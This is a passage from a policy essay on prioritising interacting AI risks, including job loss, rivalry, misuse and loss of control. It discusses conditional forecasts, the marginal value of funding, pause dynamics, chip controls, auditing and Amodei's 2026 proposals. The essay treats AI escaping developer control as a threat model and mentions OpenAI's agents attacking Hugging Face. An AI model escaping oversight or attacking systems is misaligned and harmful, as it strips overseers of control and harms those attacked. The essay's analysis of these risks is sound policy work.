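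These conditional forecasts quantify a relationship, but it need not be causal. An evaluator's finding, like an early incident, would be evidence of a danger that already existed. The institute chose its questions to find out why the two groups disagreed, not to work out what would happen if a government removed one of the dangers.

| Assessment | Does it name links? | Does it map them? | Does it give a direction? | Does it quantify them? |
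|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi study | Yes, in comments and discussion | No | Sometimes | No |
| International AI Safety Report | Yes | No | Sometimes | No |
| World Economic Forum | Yes | Yes | Yes, from trigger to consequence | Only by how often people name them |
| Lancet Commission | Yes | None in press coverage | Sometimes | None in press coverage |
| Developers' thresholds | Rarely | No | Rarely | No |
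| Forecasting Research Institute's project | Yes, for selected events | No | From an event to a changed forecast | Yes, as conditional probabilities |

### Questions that would measure an interaction

A survey could measure whether experts think mass unemployment makes loss of control more likely. It would first have to define both events precisely, so that all respondents judge the same thing. It might define mass unemployment as a rate above 15% across the rich countries for two years before 2035, and loss of control as an AI system escaping its developer's control after 2035 and killing more than a million people by 2045. The definitions put unemployment first because a catastrophe could also cause unemployment.

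The survey could then ask each expert four questions:

1. What is the chance of the employment shock?
2. If the shock happens, what is the chance of the catastrophe?
3. If the shock does not happen, what is the chance of the catastrophe?
4. If AI becomes capable enough to cause the shock, but governments prevent it by paying firms to keep their staff, what is the chance of the catastrophe?

Suppose an expert answers 20%, 8%, 4% and 7%. The first three answers imply a total risk of 4.8%, which researchers can compare with the expert's earlier direct estimate. If that estimate was 2%, at least one of the answers must be wrong. The second and third answers also seem to show that unemployment doubles the risk.

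The fourth answer shows that most of this difference has another cause. Very capable AI would both destroy more jobs and be harder to control, so the catastrophe is more likely in futures with high unemployment even if unemployment itself does little. In this expert's view, preventing the job losses would lower the risk in those futures from 8% to 7%. Since the shock has a 20% chance, preventing it would reduce the total risk by 0.2 percentage points. Someone who relied on only the first three answers would have expected a reduction of 0.8 points.

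The fourth question is harder to answer than the others because it involves a policy as well as an event. Paying firms to keep their staff might also keep people in jobs where they could check AI's work, so another way of preventing unemployment could have a different effect. A careful survey would specify the policy and perhaps test two or three.

To find out whether two risk factors strengthen each other, the survey would need estimates of the chance of catastrophe in four situations: with neither a race nor an employment shock, with only the race, with only the shock, and with both. The factors strengthen each other if, for example, a race adds three percentage points to the risk in normal times but eight after mass layoffs. The same experts have to estimate all four, because otherwise the estimates could differ just because some experts are more pessimistic than others.

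The 24 risks in the Delphi study form 276 pairs, or 552 possible one-way links, which is too many for one survey to cover. Saeri and colleagues had already decided against dividing their risks more finely because the survey was so demanding. A government concerned with job loss, rivalry, misuse and loss of control would have a more manageable task, because those four dangers have only 12 possible one-way links. Asking for the chance of each outcome with and without its supposed cause would take 24 questions.

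Conditional forecasts are also difficult to check. If the employment shock never happens, nobody will learn whether 8% was a good estimate of the risk after it. Researchers could partly address this by asking experts about smaller, more frequent events. For example, they could ask how likely a developer is to weaken a published safety commitment within a year if a rival releases a more capable model, and how likely if no rival does. With several developers and a few years of records, both situations would occur many times. The results would give direct evidence about one link between competition and safety, and help show which experts' judgements about the rarer links deserve more weight.

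## Where the next unit of effort does most good when risks are linked

To decide what to fund first, a government needs to know both how much job loss, rivalry and misuse each add to the risk of losing control of AI and how much of each danger its money could remove. A cheap rule that halved a smaller risk could do more good than heavy spending on a large risk that nobody knows how to reduce.

### What further spending buys

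Economists call the benefit of one more unit of spending its marginal value. For a government trying to prevent a catastrophe, this is how much the next million dollars would lower the probability of that catastrophe, given what everyone else is already doing. If the government funds research that a company was about to pay for anyway, the spending doesn't lower the probability.

In the invented example, the total risk was 5.2% because a race between developers and weakened institutions could each multiply a base hazard of 2%. The table shows what the government would gain by halving one of these numbers at a time.

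| Measure | Total risk afterwards | Percentage points saved | Break-even cost, compared with halving the base hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halve the base hazard, from 2% to 1% | 2.6% | 2.6 | 100% |
| Halve the chance of a race, from 50% to 25% | 3.9% | 1.3 | 50% |
| Halve the chance that job loss weakens institutions, from 30% to 15% | 4.6% | 0.6 | 23% |

If the only aim is to prevent a catastrophe, work on jobs is the better investment only if it costs less than about 23% as much as halving the base hazard. A stronger job effect would raise that figure, but at equal cost, halving the base hazard would still reduce the risk more. For example, if weakened institutions multiplied the risk by six instead of two, halving the chance that institutions weaken would cut the risk by 3 points, while halving the base hazard would cut it by 5, because weakened institutions add risk by multiplying that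 hazard.

The order can easily reverse if some measures are harder to achieve than others. If researchers spent the whole budget on control methods and cut the base hazard by only 5%, they would save 0.26 points, less than half as much as the jobs programme. For the same money, they would have to cut the base hazard by about 12% to match the jobs programme, and by 25% to match halving the chance of a race. Nobody has good estimates of what such cuts would cost.

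In the correlated version of the example, weakened institutions also made a race more likely. Halving the chance of weakened institutions would then save 1.1 points, because it would also prevent some races. This would raise the break-even cost from 23% to 39%.

Work that others have already done usually lowers the value of doing more. Suppose that halving the base hazard through control research costs $1 billion the first time and $4 billion the second, because researchers solve the easier problems first, and that halving the job effect through a jobs programme costs $500 million. At the start, control research saves 2.6 points per billion dollars and the jobs programme saves 1.2, so control research should come first. Once someone has paid for the first halving, the next saves only 0.33 points per billion, so the jobs programme becomes the better buy even though its own saving has fallen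 to 0.6.

There is little evidence on how much effort each danger receives. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), an essay by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, reports that Microsoft alone employed more than 400 people on problems such as bias and privacy in 2024. It estimates that all companies together employed about 125 researchers on preventing AI from escaping human control. That estimate is extrapolated from a 2022 projection, and neither figure includes what governments spend on unemployment. A field may also have few researchers because it has few promising projects, so we cannot tell from headcounts what another researcher would achieve.

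### When measures replace or need each other

In the example, halving both the base hazard and the chance of a race would reduce the risk by 3.25 points, less than the 3.9 points found by adding their separate effects. Because a race multiplies the base hazard, reducing either the hazard or the chance of a race makes reducing the other less useful. In the extreme case, one measure can make the other unnecessary. For example, if a catastrophe requires both a war and an engineered pathogen, preventing either is enough.

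Other measures reduce risk more when combined. Suppose researchers find a method that would halve the base hazard, but it slows developers down, so they use it only when there is no race. If a government funds only this research, the risk falls by 0.65 points, a quarter of the 2.6 points it would fall if developers always used the method. Halving the chance of a race lowers the risk by 1.3 points on its own. Doing both lowers it by about 2.3 points, more than the 1.95-point sum of the separate reductions, because avoiding a race also leads developers to use the method.

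*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) gives a hypothetical example of a similar problem. Under competitive pressure, a research team might mistake progress in AI capabilities for progress in safety, which would speed up the race and leave less time to learn how to control the results. A government could learn more by asking developers how much delay or cost they would accept to use a given method, and by checking later whether they used it.

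Measures also compete for the same money, so dealing with the worst danger first and then moving down the list can be a mistake. Martin and Pindyck (2015), in *Averting Catastrophes*, consider two disasters that are certain to happen unless prevented, each of which would halve a society's consumption. The society would give up as much as 40% of its consumption, now and later, to prevent one of them. It would give up only 60% to prevent both, because each further sacrifice hurts more as people become poorer. If preventing each disaster costs 35% of consumption, either project passes a cost-benefit test on its own, but the society does best by preventing one disaster and letting the other happen.

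In another of Martin and Pindyck's examples, there are three possible catastrophes. If a government can prevent only one, it should prevent the first. Preventing all three is better than that, but the best choice is to prevent only the second and third. A government that started by preventing the first would therefore have chosen the wrong set. This applies to projects large enough to change how rich a society is, or to very many small ones. Research on controlling AI is far too small to count as a large project, but supporting a large share of the workforce for decades might be large enough.

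In the same model, a second danger can make preventing the first more worthwhile. If there were only one disaster, society would pay 33% to prevent it instead of 40%, because it would be richer in future and would miss the lost consumption less. With fatal risks, a second danger makes preventing the first less worthwhile, because surviving one is worth less if another soon follows.

### Extinction first, or broader work

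In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom proposed a rule of thumb called maxipok, which is to maximise the probability of an outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. He reasoned that if a billion people can live on Earth at a time for another billion years, at least 10 million billion lives are at stake. Lowering the risk of losing them by a millionth of a percentage point would then be worth at least a hundred times as much as saving a million people. On this view, even a tiny effect on existential risk outweighs almost anything else a jobs programme does.

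Maxipok sets a goal and leaves open how to reach it, so it does not by itself favor working directly on extinction, though people often read it that way. Bostrom thought that saving a billion lives would almost certainly affect existential risk by enough to outweigh the direct benefit, though he could not say whether it would raise or lower that risk. He also put building humanity's general capacity to deal with future dangers ahead of reducing the small existential risks that can already be reduced. Someone who accepts maxipok should therefore fund work on jobs if it reduces existential risk more per dollar than control research does, and should put control research first only if it is the more effective of the two, as it is in the example at equal cost.

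*Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) raises a deeper objection, that people can change how good the long-term future is without changing whether humanity has one. *Beyond Existential Risk* divides the value of an action into two parts:

value of an action = (change in the chance of avoiding catastrophe × value of the future without the action) + (chance of avoiding catastrophe with the action × change in the value of that future)

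Suppose a world government would cut the risk of extinction from terrorism from 1% to zero, but would be permanently more authoritarian, making the future 5% less valuable. It would do more harm than good, because the 5% loss outweighs the 1% gain. It would still be the right choice under Maxipok, which counts only the reduction in extinction risk.

This objection matters for job loss because people who lose their economic leverage may permanently lose some of their influence, but not all of it. Helping them keep that influence could improve the future even if it didn't change the chance of an existential catastrophe. Bostrom's best reply is that all good enough civilisations may end up close to the best possible one, in which case all that matters is whether humanity becomes good enough. But a dictator with permanent control over the world could choose many kinds of society, and might not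 choose a good one even if he knew what it was.

Hendrycks and colleagues agree that existential risk deserves special attention but argue against addressing it only directly. Because one risk can worsen another, they recommend broad measures such as safety regulation, audits and holding developers legally liable for harm. For example, a company racing its rivals might spend less on information security, and its model could then leak to someone who wants to cause harm. They also warn that people get used to present harms when these are ignored, so that society may "drift into danger".

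These are good reasons to look for broad measures, but they do not show that such measures reduce risk more than narrow ones. In the worked example, a broad programme would have to cut the base hazard, the chance of a race and the chance of weakened institutions by about a third each to reduce risk as much as halving the base hazard alone. It might manage this if one rule affected all three, but a programme that spread its staff thinly over three unrelated problems probably would not. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves say that controlling AI needs proportionally more technical work than reducing the other dangers, where social measures can do more.

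### Acting without trusting the numbers

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to the whole calculation. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car crash from past crashes, and a poker player can work out the odds from the cards, but AI catastrophe has neither a record of similar events nor a precise model. Forecasters therefore rely on personal judgement, and their estimates often differ by factors of ten or more. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should not base policy on these estimates, and they prefer measures that would still help, or at least do no harm, if the assumptions behind them were wrong.

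Their main recommendation is to make society more resilient. They list three groups of "no regret" policies that they think would help however AI develops:

- protecting the foundations of democracy, including a free press and fair labour markets
- building knowledge and capacity, for example through research on AI risks, technical expertise in government and international cooperation
- practical defences, such as early warning systems, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers

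They treat other measures, such as releasing models openly, separately because these could make a superintelligence harder to control. They originally presented resilience as a defence against possible catastrophes, and *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* adds that it also matters for more diffuse harms.

Under this approach, the case for work on job disruption doesn't depend on the disputed link between unemployment and extinction. If AI systems could never escape control, none of the measures in the example would prevent a catastrophe, but a programme that helped people find work would still do some good.

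In that case, research on control would look like a waste, which is why the AI Futures Project thinks Narayanan and Kapoor's approach will neglect it. The forecasters accept that the probabilities are uncertain, but say this is no reason to act as if AI were safe. In early March 2020, for example, some people thought a COVID-19 pandemic was unlikely because the case for it relied on unproven assumptions about how the virus would spread outside China. The forecasters also object that Narayanan and Kapoor apply their standard unevenly, since they treat erosion of social trust as a risk worth acting on even though nobody has a precise model of how AI might cause that either.

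I think the forecasters are right about this. More practically, a "no regret" policy can do good in every possible future and still be a poor use of money if something else would have done more. The label helps a government decide which policies to consider, but not how to divide a budget among them. Even so, the AI Futures Project supports many of the same policies, including incident reporting and whistleblower protection, so the two sides could fund those before settling their disagreement.

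Political scientist Ian Bremmer would start with the most likely dangers. In GZERO Media's *The AI risks being ignored* (2026), he argues that p(doom), the probability that AI ends civilisation, draws attention away from what he calls p(crisis), the near-certainty that AI will contribute to dangerous events soon. His examples are cyberattacks, ransomware, biological weapons and market disruptions, which he says are already happening on a small scale.

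A high probability is a good reason to prepare, especially when the preparations will certainly be used, but probability alone doesn't determine how much harm the next dollar would prevent. Suppose a wave of ransomware is certain to cost $50 billion, and a programme would reduce the damage by 1%, saving $500 million. Another programme that cut the chance of a $10 trillion disaster from 2% to 1% would save $100 billion on average, although that disaster will probably never happen. The comparison could also go the other way, because defences against familiar attacks are often cheap and known to work. Bremmer's categories also overlap, since a biological attack could be a near-term crisis or, at the extreme, an existential catastrophe.

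### Two reasons to act on jobs or misuse

A government may help people who lose their jobs because unemployment harms them, or because it thinks unemployment makes a catastrophe more likely. Similarly, it may act against misuse to protect patients in a hospital under cyberattack, or to stop a biological weapon that could kill millions. The government should estimate the two kinds of benefit separately. If research showed that job loss had no effect on the risk of catastrophe, the case for helping the unemployed would lose only the part that depended on that effect.

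Separate estimates also help the government choose the right measure. If it counts both unemployment benefits and rules on human review of AI decisions as "work on jobs", it may fund one and expect the benefits of the other. Among measures against misuse, better fraud detection would help many people but do little for human survival, while checking who orders synthetic DNA could prevent both a limited poisoning and a pandemic.

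Job loss and misuse may also arrive at different speeds. In the Knight Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to affect employment slowly, because firms have to build products, reorganise work and deal with regulation. Attackers can skip these steps, so Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to invest now in defending places such as schools, hospitals and power grids. They admit that this requires many agencies to work together, which the American government does badly, so a measure that looks cheap on paper may cost much more in practice.

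### What would reverse the ranking

Suppose a country of 50 million people can afford only one of two equally expensive programmes. The control programme halves the base hazard. The jobs programme halves the job effect and also relieves hardship. The control programme reduces risk by two percentage points more, so the jobs programme is the better choice only if the relief is worth more than those two points. The table shows how many expected lives the two points represent if the catastrophe would kill everyone.

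| Whose lives count | With the risks in the example | If all the risks were 100 times smaller |
|---|---|---|
| The country's living citizens | 1 million | 10,000 |
| Everyone in Bostrom's billion-year future | 200 trillion | 2 trillion |

At the risks in the example, if the government values each life at $5 million, the relief would have to be worth $5 trillion. With risks 100 times smaller, it would have to be worth $50 billion, or $1,000 per citizen, which is plausible for a programme that spares many people years of unemployment. The jobs programme could therefore do more good if the risks are small and only living people count. If Bostrom's future lives count in full, the control programme does more good in both columns.

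Counting future generations therefore matters most when the risk is small. Shulman and Thornley argue in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies much more spending on preventing catastrophes, without counting people who do not yet exist. They add that a democratic government cannot base its policy on the argument from future generations, because that argument would justify extreme sacrifices by people alive today.

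Future lives may also count for much less than the table suggests. According to Harris's *Summary*, the philosopher David Thorstad's paper *High risk, low reward* finds that the case for reducing existential risk is stronger when that risk is lower. If humanity faced a 20% risk of extinction in every later century, it would probably not last long, so removing one percentage point of risk from this century would add only about five years to its future on average. If the later risk were 0.1% a century, the same reduction would add about a thousand years. Bostrom's conclusion is therefore best supported if AI is a temporary danger that people eventually learn to control.

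Timing can also change the ranking, because a programme that takes ten years to strengthen institutions cannot prevent a catastrophe in year five. If half the risk in the example came before the jobs programme took effect, the programme would reduce the risk by 0.3 points instead of 0.6, and its break-even cost would fall from 23% to about 12% of the cost of halving the base hazard. If dangerous AI is decades away, institutions have time to improve, but today's research may concern systems that nobody will be using by then. The AI Futures Project replies that people regularly regret starting late, as with climate change and antibiotic resistance.

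A government that is unsure about these assumptions can pay to test them. Suppose control research is equally likely to halve the base hazard or to cut it by only 5%. It would save about 1.4 points on average, compared with 0.6 for the jobs programme, so a government that had to choose now would fund control research. If a pilot study could show beforehand which result to expect, the government could fund the jobs programme instead when the expected cut was only 5%, and would save 1.6 points on average. Bostrom thought that funding this kind of analysis was perhaps the most cost-effective way to reduce existential risk. Narayanan and Kapoor, who reject his use of probabilities, also want governments to spend more on finding out how AI causes harm.

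## When reducing one AI risk increases another

A government that compares programmes by the risk each removes also has to subtract any risk each adds. For instance, a pause in AI development might give engineers time to make a system safe, but might also let a more careless rival finish first.

Graham and Wiener described the general problem in *Risk versus Risk* (1995), a book on health and environmental policy. They used "target risk" for the danger that policymakers want to reduce and "countervailing risk" for any danger that their measure creates or increases. For example, chlorine in drinking water kills germs but also forms by-products that may cause cancer. Policymakers often overlook countervailing risks, partly because each agency is responsible for only one kind of risk and partly because the people who would be harmed have no say.

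In the worked example, halving the base hazard cut the risk from losing control of AI by 2.6 percentage points. Suppose the programme that achieved this also raised the chance of a permanent dictatorship from 1% to 2%. An agency responsible only for loss of control would report a reduction of 2.6 points, although the combined risk had fallen by only about 1.6 points.

*The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, sorts AI's dangers into five categories: AI systems that turn against people, misuse for destruction, misuse to seize power, economic disruption, and the indirect effects of rapid change. Amodei warned that reducing some of these dangers could make others worse. Building AI carefully takes time, so democracies that do it could lose their lead over authoritarian states. A government that overreacts to AI-assisted terrorism could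 create a surveillance state. Amodei did not estimate how large these side effects would be, and the evidence for them varies.

### A pause by one company or country

A developer that pauses gains time to test its systems and improve its control over them, but competitors may overtake it. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (July 2026) reported that AI leaders increasingly agreed that a slowdown might soon be necessary, but that no single laboratory could risk slowing down alone.

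Whether a pause by the leading company backfires depends on how dangerous its rival is and how likely that rival is to finish first. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the leading company has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if it builds a very powerful system now, and a 6% chance if it first pauses for a year to work on safety. Suppose also that a rival has a 10% chance of finishing first if there is no pause, and that only the first system built affects the risk.

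| Risk of catastrophe if the rival finishes first | Total risk without a pause | A pause helps if the rival's chance of finishing first stays below |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 100% |
| 20% | 11% | 36% |
| 50% | 14% | 18% |

If the rival is no more dangerous than the leader would have been without a pause, pausing lowers the risk even if the rival will probably win. If the rival is five times as dangerous, pausing raises the risk once the rival's chance of winning passes 18%.

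A country with a large lead can therefore pause more safely than a company with a close domestic competitor. The newsletter article *America First* suggests that the United States might be able to slow down alone, because no other country can produce a model as good as the best American ones. Carelessness is one reason to fear a rival's victory, but Amodei worries mainly that China would use powerful AI to repress its citizens and dominate other countries. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) objects that Amodei does not show how a small advantage in AI models would lead to military domination.

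If all the leading developers slowed down together, none would have to fall behind the others. On 28 July 2026, employees of the main American AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatories at first, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and later more than 1,300. The signatories asked the American government to support international work on the technical means and institutions for controlling the speed of automated AI development. The blogger thezvi points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that they were asking for the means to slow down later, not for an immediate slowdown.

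Fortune (2026) reports that one of the central concerns of the letter's signatories was how recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI, interacts with another risk. Willison, a software developer who blogged about the letter, describes their concern as starting from intense competitive pressure. Faster progress would leave less time for safety work, and competition would discourage any one company from taking that time.

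A joint slowdown works only if the participants can check that the others are complying. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* compares this with the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but allowed them underground, where other countries could not reliably detect them. Satellites could count the missiles limited by later treaties, but from outside, a data centre training a new model looks like one answering customers' questions. Inspectors inside the companies could tell the difference. An agreement between countries would require each government to admit foreign inspectors or accept another way of measuring what its data centres were doing.

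### Export controls

Training advanced AI takes large numbers of specialised chips. The United States restricts China's access to them in the hope of slowing its AI development. This could also make it safer for the United States to slow its own development, because China is less likely to overtake it if China lacks computing power. Amodei made this argument in January, when he wrote that chip controls would give democracies a buffer they could "spend" on building AI more carefully.

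Controls may also harden the rivalry. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes the Chinese newspaper Global Times, which described Amodei's later call for a slowdown as an attempt to hold China back through "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies". A hostile article is weak evidence of what the Chinese government will do. But a state that expects to fall permanently behind may have reason to act before that happens, so Bauschard is right to ask how China would respond to the overwhelming American advantage that Amodei wants.

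In its scenarios for 2028, Anthropic claims the opposite, that the United States is most likely to engage China successfully on safety if it tightens the controls and keeps its lead. Events so far don't settle the matter. Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026. In November, the American government tightened its chip restrictions three days before he and Donald Trump met again, this time in China. Both leaders still promised more cooperation on AI, but neither country has agreed to slow down.

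An article in The New Indian Express applies a game model by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute to this problem. In one outcome, the leading country pauses while the trailing country sprints to catch up. The trailing country stops sprinting when it comes to see a catastrophe as more damaging, but cutting its chip supply does not have this effect. The article criticises Amodei for spending three paragraphs on chips and one sentence on sharing incident data with China.

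A government could therefore keep the controls while sharing the results of safety tests and incident investigations, leaving out details that would help China build more capable systems. It could also say what China would have to do for the controls to be relaxed. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei proposed a coalition of democracies that would share chips and admit other countries that met its standards. Those standards include a commitment to reject AI-powered repression, which the Chinese government is unlikely to make. A narrower condition, such as verified limits on the most dangerous training, might be easier to agree on. The Toda Peace Institute would assign verification to a body that works with the United Nations and has broader legitimacy than a coalition of democracies. China might trust such a body more, but it would still have to let inspectors in.

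### Restricting powerful models

Companies and governments can limit misuse by keeping the most capable models away from most people. But whoever still has access gains an advantage over everyone else.

Governments have already influenced who can use the best models. According to Fortune, Anthropic suspended Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks in 2026 to comply with export controls. OpenAI then delayed the full release of GPT-5.6 and divided access into restricted tiers, after officials found it had similar capabilities. These cases show that a few officials and companies can decide who uses a leading model, but not that anyone misused this power or that the restrictions prevented an attack.

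The benefit depends on how much the model would help an attacker. Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial did not settle this for newer models or more skilled users. The danger of concentrated power also depends on who holds it. Amodei listed AI companies and democratic governments among those that might misuse AI to seize power, and wrote in June that neither governments nor companies could safely be trusted with full control of AI.

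A restriction does less to concentrate power if it covers a dangerous ability instead of the whole model. Anthropic runs a filter that blocks answers related to biological weapons, so people can still use the model for other work. Amodei said in January that such filters accounted for close to 5% of the cost of running some models. AI companies could also give vetted hospitals and electric utilities access to stronger tools for cyber defence, under published rules and with a right of appeal. Amodei proposed that citizens facing legal or regulatory action have a right to use AI at least as capable as the government's.

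Filters offer little protection once people can download a comparable model and run it themselves. To prevent this, a government might have to restrict such open models, which would give the large companies even more power. Anthropic "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models", according to a statement Willison quotes, but it did call for action against rivals that copy a model's abilities by training on that model's answers.

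### Monitoring for misuse

Monitoring might catch someone planning a biological attack, but a government could use the same tools to find its critics. In his January essay, Amodei described an AI system that reads the population's communications and draws up a list of everyone who disagrees with the government. He noted that China already used AI surveillance in its repression of the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority.

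That is evidence that surveillance helps a repressive government, but it doesn't show that a democracy that monitors AI misuse will become repressive. A democracy can still intrude on many people's privacy for little demonstrated benefit. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US National Security Agency collected phone records in bulk, including those of millions of people who were not suspected of anything. In 2014 the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal watchdog, reported that it could not identify a single case in which the programme had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation involving a threat to the United States.

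AI could make personal records much more revealing. In June, Amodei called for a ban on American agencies buying personal data from companies and analysing it in bulk, because AI can infer intimate details from amounts of data that used to be too large to examine.

Governments can reduce this danger by monitoring the steps an attacker has to take rather than what everybody says. A supplier of synthetic DNA can check whether an order contains part of a dangerous virus without knowing the customer's political views. These checks need improvement. In a Massachusetts Institute of Technology study that Amodei cited, 36 of 38 suppliers filled an order containing the sequence of the 1918 influenza virus. AI companies could similarly block a dangerous answer automatically and give the user's records to the police only with a court order, except in an emergency.

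### How Amodei's proposals changed

In January, Amodei called stopping AI or even substantially slowing it "fundamentally untenable", arguing that authoritarian countries would continue. He favoured chip controls and laws requiring companies to disclose their safety practices, followed by stronger rules if the evidence justified them. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*, found his remedies more valuable than his warnings.

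By June he wanted binding rules. Models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power would have to be tested by an outside body for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could worsen the other three. The government could block a model that failed, but only because of these dangers and with protections against political favouritism. He proposed separate measures for workers, including tax incentives for firms that avoid layoffs and insurance for people who have to take a lower-paid job.

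*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) called for AI companies to slow down because AI had begun to speed up its own development and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. Amodei thought a pause would have achieved little in 2023 because models then were too simple to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous AI, but that an extra year or two of work on current models could be far more useful.

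Amodei's plan had three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators access similar to that of employees, developers in democratic countries would agree on limits to progress, and democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. In November, Amodei (2026) added legal speed limits to the plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. He still called a complete stop or pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

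This change is partly a response to new evidence about what researchers could do with more time. It doesn't solve the problem of authoritarian competitors raised in January, so the plan still depends on chip controls. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he also wanted stronger protection against the theft and copying of American models. The New Indian Express sees an unresolved tension in asking America to both slow down and widen its lead. America could do both if the controls slow China more than America slows itself, but that outcome is also the most likely to alarm China.

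Critics point to Anthropic's commercial interests. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that competition makes AI more dangerous but notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public. His *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) adds that Amodei was not concerned enough to delay the offering. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that the proposed rules would burden new competitors and protect established companies.

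Amodei's plan could also enable companies to act as a cartel. It would exempt them from competition law so that they could agree how fast to progress, and they might use the exemption to protect their profits as well. The government could limit the exemption to safety, require an official to attend the meetings and forbid any discussion of prices or customers. Requiring tests only for models above a threshold of computing power would spare most small companies, but not a newcomer trying to build a leading model.

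Amodei replies that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead to act on its mission. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi thinks its record is mixed. Even if Amodei's motives are good, a company that benefits from a rule should not design or enforce it. Amodei accepts part of this, writing in November that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution".

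### Measures that could reduce several risks

Graham and Wiener recommended looking for "risk-superior" measures, which reduce the target risk without increasing other risks. People often suggest outside auditing, incident reporting and better security for AI models as measures of this kind.

| Measure | Loss of control | Misuse | Rivalry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside auditing | Can reveal weak containment or monitoring | Can test whether filters stop dangerous requests | Helps companies trust each other's promises |
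| Incident reporting | Shows which failures keep happening | Warns other likely victims | Helps governments avoid blaming the wrong state |
| Model security | Keeps stolen copies from less careful developers | Keeps models from criminals | Protects the lead of a developer that slows down |

During their pilot review at OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research found weaknesses, which is some evidence that auditing works. But auditors reduce the risk only if somebody makes the company fix what they find. Karpf points out that bank supervisors, whom Amodei cites as a model, are effective because the government can punish the banks. Similarly, thezvi doubts that audits will have enough force, and says that companies have not given evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

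The auditors also need to be independent. The American Conservative reports that Anthropic hired the consultancy Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years. It also objects that METR, which says it takes no money from AI companies, gets some of its funding from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Amodei's sister. These ties do not show that any finding was biased, but a company that chooses and pays its own evaluator can replace one it dislikes. A regulator could assign the evaluators and pay them from a fee charged to every developer.

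Auditing can also conflict with security. Every evaluator with as much access as an employee is another person a spy could recruit. Companies could vet evaluators and have them work only on company computers, but overly tight restrictions would prevent evaluators from doing their job.

Incident reporting has a similar problem, since criminals could use a detailed public report to repeat an attack. A rule could require companies to report incidents to a regulator within days and publish the details after fixing the weakness. Australia would have learnt of the Medicare breach much sooner under such a rule.

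Model security is the clearest example of a measure that reduces several risks at once. It also lets a leader slow down while losing less of its lead, because a rival cannot steal its work. However, a rival that can no longer sabotage a project may fear it more.

None of these measures does much about job loss. A slowdown in developing new models might give workers more time to adapt, but firms could keep replacing them with the models they already have. Amodei's proposed insurance for displaced workers would help them directly but would not make AI easier to control.

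## What happens to attention and support when the risks are campaigned on together

When several AI risks are in the news at once, they compete for newspaper space, politicians' time and donations. Critics of the extinction warnings fear that these warnings will draw attention and money away from the harms AI already does. But some people who fear extinction hope that anger about jobs, children or data centres will bring them supporters they could not win by talking about extinction.

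### Whether talk of extinction distracts people

In June 2023, a *Nature* editorial, which *Big bang, low bar* quotes and disputes, called for an end to talk of an AI doomsday when AI was already posing risks. A month later, the researcher Blake Richards and three co-authors explained in the magazine *Noema* how such talk might distract from existing risks. People and institutions have limited attention, and they take cues from each other about where to direct it, so a whole society can end up focusing on the same thing. A minister who spends the week on extinction can't spend it on biased hiring software, even if she cares about both.

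People's attention is limited, but spending more of it on extinction doesn't necessarily leave less for AI's other risks. The time could come from subjects unrelated to AI, and a frightening story about AI could make people more curious about its other effects.

Another version of the argument is that talk of extinction makes AI sound powerful, which attracts investment and hype and so draws effort away from addressing present harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) offers a simpler explanation, that ChatGPT caused both the investment and much of the worry about extinction. In that case, the two would rise together even if neither affected the other. Technology executives who lobby for self-regulation may well distract politicians from present harms, but they can do that without mentioning extinction.

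*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments that tested the claim on 10,800 people between February and June 2024. Study 1 had 3,000 American participants, Study 2 had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and Study 3 had 4,800 Americans. One group read five headlines and opening passages about existential threats from AI, another read about immediate harms, and a third read about benefits. A control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten the texts from real news items in the style of the *New York Times*, so that they would differ between groups in subject but not in style.

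Participants then rated whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years and how much they would matter. The table shows how the extinction headlines changed the ratings. Hoes and Gilardi preregistered 69 hypotheses. Testing so many makes a fluke more likely, so the last column shows whether each result was still statistically significant after they corrected for this.

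| What people rated | Study | Change | Significant after correction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's ability to cause existential harm | 1 | +0.28 on a 5-point scale | Yes |
| | 3 | +0.25 on a 5-point scale | Yes |
| AI's ability to cause immediate harm | 1 | +0.18 on a 5-point scale | Yes |
| | 3 | +0.12 on a 5-point scale | No |
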